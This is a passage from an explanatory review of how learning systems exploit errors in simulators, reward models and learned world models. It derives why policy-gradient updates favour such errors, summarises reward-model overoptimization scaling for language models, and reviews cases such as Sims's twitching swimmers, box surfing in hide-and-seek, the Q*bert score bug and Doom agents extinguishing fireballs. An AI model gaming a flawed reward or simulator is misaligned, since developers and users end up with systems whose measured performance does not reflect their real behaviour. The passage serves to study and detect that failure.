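Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and Gₜ is the discounted return from that step onward. The expression ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely in that state. The update scales each action's contribution by the return that followed it. The formula has no term for physical plausibility. It contains only the states, actions and rewards from the simulated run, not the transition model.

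The push toward the error also gets stronger as the policy uses the error more. For example, a policy might face a single decision between an ordinary action worth 1 point and a glitch worth 6. If the policy has one adjustable weight and chooses the glitch with probability p, the average change in the weight at each update is proportional to 5p(1 − p). When p is 0.1%, this change is tiny because the policy almost never tries the glitch. With a learning rate of 1 and exact averages, p takes about 200 updates to climb from 0.1% to 50%, but only about 3 more to pass 90%. A team that watched the first 100 updates would see p rise to just 0.2% and could conclude that the glitch was harmless.

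Random noise behaves differently. If each reward is off by a fresh random amount with a standard deviation of 5, then the average over 10,000 trials is off by only about 0.05. An error that adds 0.5 every time still adds 0.5 after 10,000 trials. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove both halves of this for REINFORCE. Noise that averages zero leaves the expected update unchanged, and the extra scatter it causes shrinks in proportion to the number of trials. With a repeatable error in the reward, the expected update becomes

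gradient of the true return + gradient of the total error collected,

and no number of trials removes the second term. The term is zero if the policy cannot change how much of the error it collects, as in the earlier simulator that adds 10 points to every score. The proofs cover errors in the reward while the physics is correct. A fixed error in the physics enters the update in the same way, though, because a policy's simulated value is its real value plus an error, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

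Rerunning a winning policy with fresh random numbers helps distinguish luck from a simulator error, at least partly. A lucky score will fall, but a score that comes from a flaw in the simulator will be just as high. Repeated tests in the same simulator can therefore make a team more confident in a policy that does not work.

### What a learner does not find

A learner will not exploit every error, because many errors do not raise its score. If the simulated floor is too slippery in one corner of a room, a robot scores badly there and learns to avoid that corner. The robot gains nothing from the error, though it may miss a useful shortcut in the real room.

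Whether exploiting an error increases a learner's return also depends on how long the error takes to reach and how heavily the learner discounts later rewards. Suppose an ordinary policy earns 1 point at every step, while another earns nothing for 100 steps and then reaches a glitch worth 5 points per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the glitch-seeking policy has the higher return, 183 compared with 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is only about 0.001, compared with 10 for the ordinary policy.

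Some errors would raise the return but are hard to reach. If a glitch requires ten exact actions in a row, with four choices each time, a program that acts at random will produce the sequence about once in a million attempts. Unless completing part of the sequence also raises the return, training updates do not steer the program toward the glitch. Fast simulators weaken this protection. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained game-playing policies at about 135,000 steps per second. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per step occurs roughly every eight seconds. But each extra action makes the sequence four times rarer, so a glitch that needs 20 exact actions would still be out of reach of random search.

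A learner can find some simulator errors without luck because ordinary improvement leads to them. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, give the example of a robot arm that has to reach a lightbulb. A barrier blocks the direct path in reality but is missing from the simulator. The original policy, which comes from real-world data, takes a slow route around the barrier. Training in the simulator shortens the route until the arm goes straight for the bulb, and on the real robot it would hit the barrier. Missing obstacles and unrealistically favorable friction are probably more worrying than unusual glitches, since a learner encounters them just by getting faster.

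### Exploitation against the amount of optimization

If selection and steering work as described, more optimization should produce more exploitation, at least up to a point. The clearest measurements come from language models, where the imperfect part is the reward rather than the physics. Developers train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on human comparisons between pairs of answers, and then optimize the language model against it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) builds on a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which measured optimization by the KL divergence K, a standard gauge of how far a policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. True quality at first rose in proportion to √K, but beyond some point it stalled or fell, even as optimization against the reward model continued.

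Aouad and colleagues add the amount of data. They prove that the true gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimization can thus buy improvement until K reaches roughly the logarithm of the useful data, and the guarantee then stops rising. In experiments with a large model standing in for human judges, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The data requirement is steep. To double the attainable gain, one has to raise the amount of useful data to roughly its fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

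The theory treats optimization as picking from a series of independent normal draws, the same problem as in the table of candidates above. Picking the best of N answers corresponds to a K of about log N, so it is almost pure selection. The model chooses only once and can't return to a favorable error step after step as the drone can, so the curve may understate the danger in a simulator.

Kieto's experiment used long episodes of a multiplayer online battle arena, a game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The policy trained only in a neural network's imitation of the game. Two training runs reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six further updates. These collapses happened repeatedly, and the two runs needed nine resets between them. The simulated reward gave almost no warning, since its correlation with real wins during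 a collapse was only 0.23. Real kills and deaths fell along with the wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting.

The network's predictions of how often towers fall were well calibrated on its training games. But on the final policy's games, the version from before the continuous retraining predicted 1.79 times as many falling towers as there really were. The policy had steered toward games where the network's errors were large and in the policy's favor, although they were small on ordinary data.

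Lowering the learning rate made each update about a third as large, but the policy still collapsed after the same number of updates, so the distance it had moved did not determine when it collapsed. Removing the reward's penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates, which suggests that the reward's design contributed to it. None of these runs was repeated from a different random starting point.

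Planning also allows the amount of optimization to be varied. Instead of training a policy beforehand, a planner searches a model for a good sequence of actions each time it has to act. The survey *Physical AI* warns that such searches favor actions with overestimated returns, and that more candidates and longer plans increase the exposure to error. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow gradients through a learned model with planners that sample at random. With plans of 10 steps, every planner overestimated its return by 2.05 to 2.19, and the planner that only follows gradients was the least optimistic. With 30 steps, the overestimates were 2.41 to 2.56, and the same planner was the most optimistic, as it was with 20 steps. The paper found no evidence that a hybrid of the two methods exploits the model more than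 sampling does. The larger overestimates for longer plans fit the survey's warning, but the short and long plans were not all tested on the same set of models. The paper attributes the optimism to its method of estimating value beyond the end of the plan, which was deliberately tilted toward high outcomes, so the search may account for little of it.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when a learned model was used to swing up a two-link pendulum. The paper suggests this is because the plans were short and the program made a new one at every step. Replanning in particular limits how far the program can follow an error in the model. If the model wrongly predicts that an action will lead to a high reward, the next real observation reveals the mistake, and the program plans again from the true state. A policy that trains entirely in simulation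 gets no such correction until someone runs it on the real system.

A policy that has exploited its simulator's errors may still work in reality. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained robot policies in a video-predicting model, and in several comparison runs the policies partly collapsed into actions that earned high reward only because the model's predictions were false. Many of these policies still transferred well to the real robot. However, *PlayWorld* warns that training can gradually make a policy exploit false predictions more, so that its simulated results improve while its real success rate falls.

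## Cases from games, evolved designs and robot simulators

By 1994, well before deep reinforcement learning, researchers had seen evolutionary algorithms exploit simulator errors. These algorithms score a population of candidate designs, copy the best ones with small random changes, discard the rest and repeat. The score, called fitness, corresponds to the return in reinforcement learning. Like the policy-gradient update, this procedure has no term for physical plausibility, so it keeps designs that score well because of a simulator error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, several of which arose from simulator errors.

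### Numerical integration

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that drove their joints. When he selected for swimming, some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats rates of change as constant during each time step. This was accurate enough for ordinary motion, but in fast motion the errors accumulated and gave the creatures free energy.

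A block bouncing on a frictionless spring shows why fast twitching pays. If the time step is h seconds and the block oscillates at ω radians per second, Euler's method multiplies the block's energy at every step by

1 + (ωh)²,

although the true energy never changes. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a block that bounces once a second has about 1.5 times its original energy after one second. A block that bounces five times a second has about 12,000 times as much. Sims patched the simulator, and later creatures moved in ways that did not break the laws of physics.

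A later project by Cheney and colleagues, which evolved the shapes of soft robots, had a related problem. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision, and the physics engine then pushed them back out. The repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

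The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step. An engineer who had checked the simulator only on large robots would have found short time steps and small errors. Because the size of the error depended on the design, selection could make the simulator less accurate as well as favor designs that exploited existing inaccuracies.

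### Contact and collision

When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures exploited a bug in the collision code by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together, which threw them into the air. Sims removed this bug too.

The developers of *NERO*, a 2005 video game in which robot characters evolve during play, found a similar bug. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers fixed it, the robots walked around the walls.

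*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case from reinforcement learning, OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Two teams trained in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

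The researchers expected the learning to stop at that point, which the default training setup reached after about 130 million games. But after 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, and if it held the box beneath it, the box moved too. A person standing on a crate could not do this because they would have nothing to push against.

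*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later collection of such cases, calls box surfing a bug in the physics simulator. Baker and colleagues describe it, more accurately, as a flaw in the environment's design. The engine probably computed the motion correctly from a force that the designers should not have allowed. The designers left the loophole in place, and the hiders learned to lock every box before building a shelter.

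Other tricks did rely on contact physics. A summary on Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that hiders exploited the physics to remove ramps from the arena. Seekers found they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it forever, so the researchers added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside the play area. Running away is a sensible way to hide, so this behavior exploited a gap in the game's rules more than an error in its physics.

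Contact is still a weak point in robot simulators, partly because, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, engines test for collisions only at separate moments. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes one policy for standing up from the floor that was trained with a simplified set of collision shapes. It also did well in a simulation with the full shapes, but transferred poorly to the real robot. The researchers blame a mismatch between expected and actual contact.

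The test with the full shapes is evidence against exploitation, although the result resembles it. A policy that depended on the simplified shapes should have done worse once the simulation used the full ones, and this one did not. Either both models share an error that the policy relied on, or the policy was not robust enough for real contact.

### Overflow

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for a system that brings aircraft to a stop as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable wound on two drums, and the software varies the braking pressure on the drums. The fitness score depended partly on keeping mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot low. Feldt expected a long search, but the algorithm produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

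After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt suspected the simulator. Some solutions braked so hard that the calculated force was too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading, so a force that could have killed the pilot received a perfect score.

The designer's safety penalty vanished in the most dangerous cases. This also helps explain why the search found the error so quickly, since a random first attempt at a brake controller can easily brake much too hard, without a long series of improvements. Lehman and colleagues don't say how Feldt corrected the force calculation, but the experience led to early work on using evolution to find software bugs.

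Overflow also occurred in the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner often used to test reinforcement learning. It is rewarded mainly for forward speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) trained it with an algorithm that learns a model of the simulator and uses it to plan. They also searched automatically over hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate and the length of the plans. In one version of the search, many agents trained side by side, and copies of the best fifth regularly replaced the worst fifth.

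In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that some of their simulated agents stopped running and cartwheeled instead. The five best agents in one search averaged about 50,000 points, while agents that ran normally mostly scored around 10,000. Some cartwheeled so fast that the physics engine, MuJoCo, failed with an overflow error, and its log contained warnings of huge or undefined accelerations and an unstable simulation. The researchers left the simulator unrepaired and cut off the training curves at the point where a third of the agents had stopped because of the error.

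Agents developed the cartwheel from stumbling, which at first lowered their scores. Another version of the search returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their scores dropped, so it removed those that stumbled before they could turn the fall into a roll. It produced a fast run but never the higher-scoring cartwheel.

It is less clear how much the agents gained from an error. The overflow ended the run, so the agents can hardly have been optimizing for it. Zhang and colleagues describe a bug that lets the forward speed rise toward infinity, but do not identify the mechanism. Cartwheeling is a legitimate way to move fast in a simulator, and there was no real half-cheetah to compare it with.

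### Missing physics

A simulator can also calculate everything correctly but leave out a physical law that matters. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They used an evolutionary algorithm and calculated fitness with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, and the next result had a very low energy but broke another physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

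Current robot simulators often omit some of the physics of motors. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so it can deliver less torque at high speed. *OmniXtreme* (2026), which trains humanoids for fast and acrobatic movement, notes that simulators often cap torque at a fixed value regardless of speed. Power is torque times speed, so a simulated motor that supplies 100 newton-meters at any speed delivers 1,000 watts at 10 radians per second and 3,000 watts at 30. A policy trained to maximize speed or jump height has an incentive to use the extra power. *OmniXtreme* adds a realistic limit on the combination of torque and speed to the simulator, as well as friction losses inside the motor.

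*Contact-UAN* (2026) compares policies for a jumping humanoid robot trained with and without a learned correction to the simulated motors. After fine-tuning on the task reward, the policy trained without the correction failed on landing when the researchers ran it on the real robot. The policy trained with the correction jumped higher and landed stably, even when someone pushed the robot. The researchers call the failure "consistent with" exploitation of errors in the motor model.

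That wording is appropriately cautious, because a landing puts large, sudden loads on the motors, and even a policy that had gained nothing from the motor errors might fall. In separate tests, each policy walked a 30-foot course five times at each of three commanded speeds. The corrected policy followed the commands as well as the uncorrected one but used less torque. So the uncorrected policy was at least wasting effort on the real robot, and a simulator with idealized motors may not have penalized that waste.

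The foot-jittering policy in *The Open Ant* is another probable case. It used bang-bang control, which switches a motor between its extremes. Real motors would lag too much to follow such rapid switching. The researchers suspect errors in the simulated dynamics or contact but do not say which mattered.

Other gaps in a simulator's physics cause failures with little sign of exploitation. In *FALCON* (2025), a humanoid learned to carry loads in a simulator that did not model heat. It carried more than 3 kilograms per arm in simulation, but on the real robot, loads above 2 kilograms per arm overheated the motors, especially in the wrists. The robot could still pull a cart, which needs only short bursts of force. The policy may have used postures that strain the wrists because nothing in training discouraged them, but the paper does not test this.

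Static friction is the extra resistance a joint has to overcome before it starts to move. According to *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot called Saturn Lite walked satisfactorily only after the researchers included this friction in the simulator and varied it during training. Leaving it out made the simulated joints too easy to move, which helped the robot in simulation. However, the error probably helped nearly every gait, so it would have had little effect on how the gaits ranked against each other.

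### Game logic

In games, the error is often in the rules as programmed. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter used a simple evolution strategy to train neural networks to maximize their scores in eight Atari games. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network with 1.7 million weights, played an episode with each, and moved the network toward a weighted average of the best 50.

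In Q*bert, where the player hops around a set of platforms, one network completed the first level and then jumped about, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million, though the game did not move on to the next level. The previous record was about 24,000. The researchers discovered this by watching the network play. They did not know what caused the bug, and, according to Lehman and colleagues, neither did the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version.

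The exploit was unreliable. The researchers tested the network in 30 games, each starting with a random wait of up to 30 steps, and 22 ended with a low score. The average score was about 263,000. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100, so someone who ran the experiment once could easily have missed the bug.

The researchers also found a network that repeatedly jumped off the platform to lure an enemy to its death. Published accounts disagree about whether it was exploiting a bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points from the kill to gain a new one, which would mean the network was using the normal rules. Lehman and colleagues, whose coauthors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that the game failed to count the lost life, which would be a bug.

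Another program won by crashing its opponents. In 1997, students in a course at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One student's evolved network could choose squares extremely far away. When it did so early in a game, the other programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and forfeited. As with Q*bert, the game was not a simulation of a real task in which the strategies might have ranked differently.

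### Errors that lower the score

Simulator errors can also hurt a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines benchmarks that measure how well robot policies handle objects in simulation. In one example, a policy sets down a can correctly. Within a single time step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, although no part of the robot is touching it, and its kinetic energy increases about 12,000-fold. The can flies away, and the benchmark records a failure.

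The researchers tested more than ten policies and often found such failures. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and flags any object that starts moving faster than gravity or contact with the robot can explain. It then replays the episode exactly and reruns it with one simulation setting changed. The same error would help a policy whose reward depended on how far it could throw the can. Whether a learner exploits or avoids an error therefore depends on the task as well as the simulator.

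A simulator error can also make a task harder, so that the learner has to work around it. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, and the search took five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, they found that a change to the simulator had disabled its main motor. The arm was reaching distant targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot around.

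### Real hardware in the loop

Scoring every candidate on the hardware itself avoids errors in a model of the hardware. Adrian Thompson did this with a chip with internal connections that software can rearrange. He used an evolutionary algorithm to search for an arrangement that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, one arrangement did so perfectly.

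The circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson switched off elements that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a subtle electromagnetic coupling between the parts. A conventional circuit simulator would probably have left out such an effect, so the search could not have used it.

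The circuit ran on a real chip, so there was no simulator error. But if the circuit is meant to work on many chips and at many temperatures, testing it on one chip in one room is an imperfect model of those conditions. The circuit that performs best in that test can do worse than another elsewhere, just as the best design in a simulator can do worse than another in the real world.

Learning on hardware can produce behavior that tolerates differences between machines. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers on simple two-wheeled robots that had to drive toward a light. Many of the robots approached it by spinning, which looked inefficient but tolerated differences between individual robots better than the standard design did. Hardware can also change during training. *The Open Ant* notes that simulator exploits were not a concern when the robot learned directly on hardware, but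 over time the robot wore holes in its feet. Its later policies were therefore trained on a slightly different machine from its earlier ones.

### The strength of the evidence

These cases show that optimizers exploit simulator errors. They are weaker evidence about how much this matters for real machines, because the older and newer cases are missing different evidence.

| Case | Error raised the simulated score | Correcting the error helped | Real-world test |
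|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Yes | Yes | None |
| Aircraft brake | Yes | Not reported | None |
| Half-cheetah | Unclear | Not tried | None |
| Jittering feet | Probably | Not reported | Failed |
| Humanoid jump | Not shown | Yes | Failed |
| Humanoid getting up | Apparently not | Not in simulation | Transferred poorly |

In the older cases, researchers often found the exact fault, but nobody built the creature or landed the aircraft in the real world. In the recent robotics cases, a real machine failed, but the researchers did not measure how much of the simulated score came from the error. The robot with spoked wheels described earlier comes closest to providing both kinds of evidence, because it failed on the real bumps and in the corrected simulation.

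Published collections also mix simulator errors with badly stated rewards. Sims's first walking creatures evolved into tall towers that fell over, because fitness measured average speed over ten seconds and falling is fast. The physics was right, and Sims fixed the problem by letting the creatures settle before measuring their speed. Lehman and colleagues list such cases separately from software bugs and write that they are probably the most common kind of surprise in the field. But they include Punch's carbon atoms in the same category, although the fault there was in a physical model. The two kinds of error are hard to separate when the physical model also calculates the score.

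These stories can't be used to estimate how often learners exploit simulator errors, because of how they were chosen and publicized. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They didn't ask for experiments in which nothing odd happened. The half-cheetah study became famous in a similar way. One coauthor writes in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that a thread about the study went viral and that the case is now on DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples.

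The collections may also miss many cases. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers usually treat such results as a nuisance and fix the bug without publishing the story. Subtle exploitation is also harder to notice. The researchers above caught the problem because a creature moved absurdly, a score was suspiciously good or the program crashed. A walking policy that gained 5% from simulated friction set slightly too high would show none of these signs. According to *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025), two walking policies can have similar simulated returns but fall at different rates on hardware.

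People who build these environments think the problem is common. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about hide-and-seek, says that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. This is an informed view, but the post gives no count.

A more systematic approach is to train policies in one physics engine and test them in another. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, did this for five standard tasks, training each combination of task, algorithm and engine 100 times from different random starting points. For balancing a pole with one of the algorithms, TD3, the average scores out of 200 were:

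| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 182 | 2 |
| MuJoCo | 112 | 199 |

Policies trained in Bullet rank first by 70 points when tested in Bullet, but last by 197 points when tested in MuJoCo. If Bullet stood for the simulator and MuJoCo for reality, this would be a large reversal. The averages cover 100 runs of each kind, so the result is much harder to dismiss as an anecdote.

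Even so, it does not show how often policies exploit physics errors. The two versions of the task were implemented separately and may differ in more than their physics, and a policy can fail in a new engine without having gained from any error in the old one. Transfer also varied widely between tasks and algorithms. Policies trained in MuJoCo with another algorithm, DDPG, averaged only 17 points in MuJoCo but 105 in Bullet, which was new to them.

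## Cases from learned world models

Engineers wrote the simulators in the cases above. A world model is a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings, so nobody writes its equations of motion. In Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), *World Models*, a survey, the definition is a network that estimates

p(next state, next observation, reward | current state, action),

where the state is usually the network's own compressed summary of what has happened so far. To train one, researchers record a robot or a game together with the actions. They then adjust the network's weights so that it gives a high probability to whatever came next in the recording. A typical loss to minimize is

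−(1/n) Σ log p(oₜ₊₁ | history up to t, aₜ),

the average over n recorded steps, where o is an observation and a an action. The trained network can take its own prediction as the new present and predict again. Repeating this produces whole episodes in which a policy can practice without the real system.

### How learned errors differ from a physics engine's

A world model's training loss covers only recorded steps. If the robot never dropped a box in the recordings, nothing in training penalizes wrong predictions about dropped boxes. If it rarely dropped one, getting those steps wrong would barely change the average loss, as with the drone simulator's patch of air. The model's accuracy therefore depends on what was recorded, whereas a physics engine applies the same contact law to a box even in positions no one has observed.

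In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a network with 350 million weights to predict images, using 200 tasks from a set of 210 simulated control tasks with 427 hours of video. In maps of four tasks, signs of error were concentrated at the edges of the region the recordings covered. On the ten tasks left out of training, the network's predicted images were about 12 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. After further training that included 50 episodes from each new task, they were 0.7 to 3.9 decibels better than repeating it, depending on how the actions in those episodes were chosen.

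Better images did not always make the model more useful. Hansen and Wang also had a planner use the model to choose actions, and scored the results from 0 to 1. The score on the new tasks was 0.28 before the extra training, 0.23 after training on random actions and 0.36 after training on human play. They ran only three episodes per task, so the drop to 0.23 could be chance.

Errors in a world model also tend to look plausible, because the network has learned to produce ordinary-looking scenes. Hansen and Wang describe a network that redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data. In an example from *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026), the predicted agent had drifted by step 17 into a part of the maze that the real agent never visited. Nothing in the prediction revealed the mistake, and each wrong frame became the starting point for the next. The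 errors were also concentrated in small areas. In long predictions, the 20% of image patches that the paper's detector ranked most suspicious held over 80% of the error. The average error over a whole image can therefore be low even if the network has misplaced the one object that matters.

Learned world models have no built-in conservation laws. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* lists, as typical false predictions, objects that pass through each other, teleport or disappear. Physics engines break conservation laws too, as when Sims's swimming creatures gained free energy. But an object in a physics engine normally exists until the program deletes it, and an engineer who finds a fault can often correct the code responsible. A learned world model has no code that keeps an object in existence, so engineers usually try to fix such errors by training it on more data.

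### The agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The agent plays a scenario from the video game Doom in which it must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller inside this learned game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), notes that the pair never trained the agent in the real game.

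In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. This worked only in the learned version of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually succeed by reaching states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

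The controller also read the second network's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing all the internal states of a game engine. Going by the sizes they give, 1,024 of the controller's 1,088 weights apply to that memory and only 64 to the compressed image. The controller could therefore respond directly to any pattern in the memory that preceded a fireball.

Their remedy was to make the learned game more random. The second network predicts a range of possible outcomes, and a setting called temperature controls how often the simulator picks an unlikely one. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

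| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | Not given | 210 |

The gap is widest at a temperature of 0.10, but that result is a poor example of exploitation. The monsters never fired, so almost any policy would have scored about 2,100. The learned game was close to a trivial model in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' sense, with no ranking of policies to get wrong. The agent had nothing to learn from, so it did about as well as random play in the real game. The agent that put out fireballs is a much better example, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't report a separate score for it.

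Randomness helps because a trick that needs one exact response from the network fails when the response varies. The fall in real-game scores at 1.30 suggests that too much randomness makes the learned game too hard to learn from. Scores in the learned game fall as the temperature rises, so choosing by them would have picked 0.10, the worst setting in the real game. Finding that 1.15 was best required tests in the real game.

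For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop of running the agent in the real environment, adding the new recordings to the training data, and retraining the model and the agent. Two robotics projects from 2026 used versions of this loop against policies that had exploited their models.

### Predicting success whatever the robot does

Robot world models have a further weakness because many of their recordings show a person or a policy doing the task correctly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a short proof of why this matters. Suppose the recordings contain only one action for each situation x, written π(x). For any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action, there is another,

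h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

that ignores the action and fits the recordings equally well. For example, if the gripper always closes when it is beside a cup, "the gripper is beside the cup, so the cup rises" fits as well as "the gripper closes on the cup, so the cup rises". The proof shows only that the data permit such a model, not that training produces one.

To check real models, Xu and colleagues altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by making the robot let go too early, and ran them in a physics simulator to see which ones failed. On one set of tasks, a released model rated 79% of 484 failures above 0.5 on a scale where higher values mean success. Its average ratings for failures and successes were nearly the same, at 0.601 and 0.603. On another set, it rated only 2.5% of failures above 0.5, but also rated 99.7% of successes at or below 0.5. The underlying fault is therefore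 that the model's ratings are insensitive to the action, which can make them too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

In an experiment with a real robot arm, researchers adapted a second model using only successful demonstrations. The model then predicted images resembling success for 65 of 71 failed attempts to move a cup. That count comes from an automatic image comparison, which seems to overcount successes. In a separate test with 15 failures, it counted 13 of the predictions as successes, while human raters counted 8.

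These tests did not involve training a policy to exploit the errors, but *WoVR* (2026) warns that false predictions of success give reinforcement learning an incentive to exploit them.

### The box that jumped into the robot's hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, observed this with a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. Their world model has 1.4 billion weights and generates the robot's camera view. They trained it on 16.5 hours of unstructured play with the real robot, then trained policies entirely inside it, without imitating demonstrations. The reward came from a classifier that recognized frames resembling those a person had labeled as showing the task.

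Some policies found prediction errors that earned them reward. In one predicted episode, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid toward it. The first error plausibly arose because the hand was usually holding the box in that pose in the recordings, so the network predicted the box there. The paper does not test this explanation.

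The researchers recorded the exploiting policies running on the real robot, where the box presumably didn't move. They added these recordings to the training data, fine-tuned the world model and trained again. Seven rounds produced 4.4 hours of new data, about a fifth of the final total. Images from before and after the update show that the model no longer moves the box in these two episodes.

The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials. The paper gives no success rate for policies trained before the repairs, so we can't tell how much the repairs helped. A policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. Another, trained in the same world model with the standard algorithm PPO, succeeded in only 1 of 10, so repairing the model was not enough by itself.

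The researchers also searched for errors themselves. Using a virtual reality headset, they moved around inside the world model, noted where it behaved badly and recorded more data there. They call the two searches complementary but do not compare their results.

### Missed grasps that the model counted as successes

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found a similar error and measured success before and after repairing it. They trained a network to improve a robot arm's plans for picking up a cube and placing it at a target, by testing the plans in a world model. When they inspected failed episodes, they found that one of their two world models, LeWM, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. A better planner could not have fixed this, because the plan already looked successful in the model.

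They ran the trained planners in the task's physics simulator, which stood in for reality, and collected 3,600 episodes per round. They mixed these equally with the original expert data, fine-tuned the world models and retrained the planners. The results for targets 25 steps away were:

| World model | Raw success before | Raw success after | Rescaled score before | Rescaled score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
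| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

The paper labels the raw rates "easy" and the rescaled scores "hard", but both describe the same episodes. An arm that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time on this benchmark. The rescaled score therefore measures how much of the remaining 44 points a planner gains:

(raw success − 56) / 44 × 100.

For LeWM before the repair, this is 36.7 / 44, or 83.4%. The rescaling is sensible, but it makes the improvements look more than twice as large. In raw terms, failures fell from 7.3% to 5.0% with LeWM and from 14.7% to 6.7% with PLDM. Each planner was tested on 150 episodes, so LeWM gained three or four successes, while PLDM's more convincing gain was 12.

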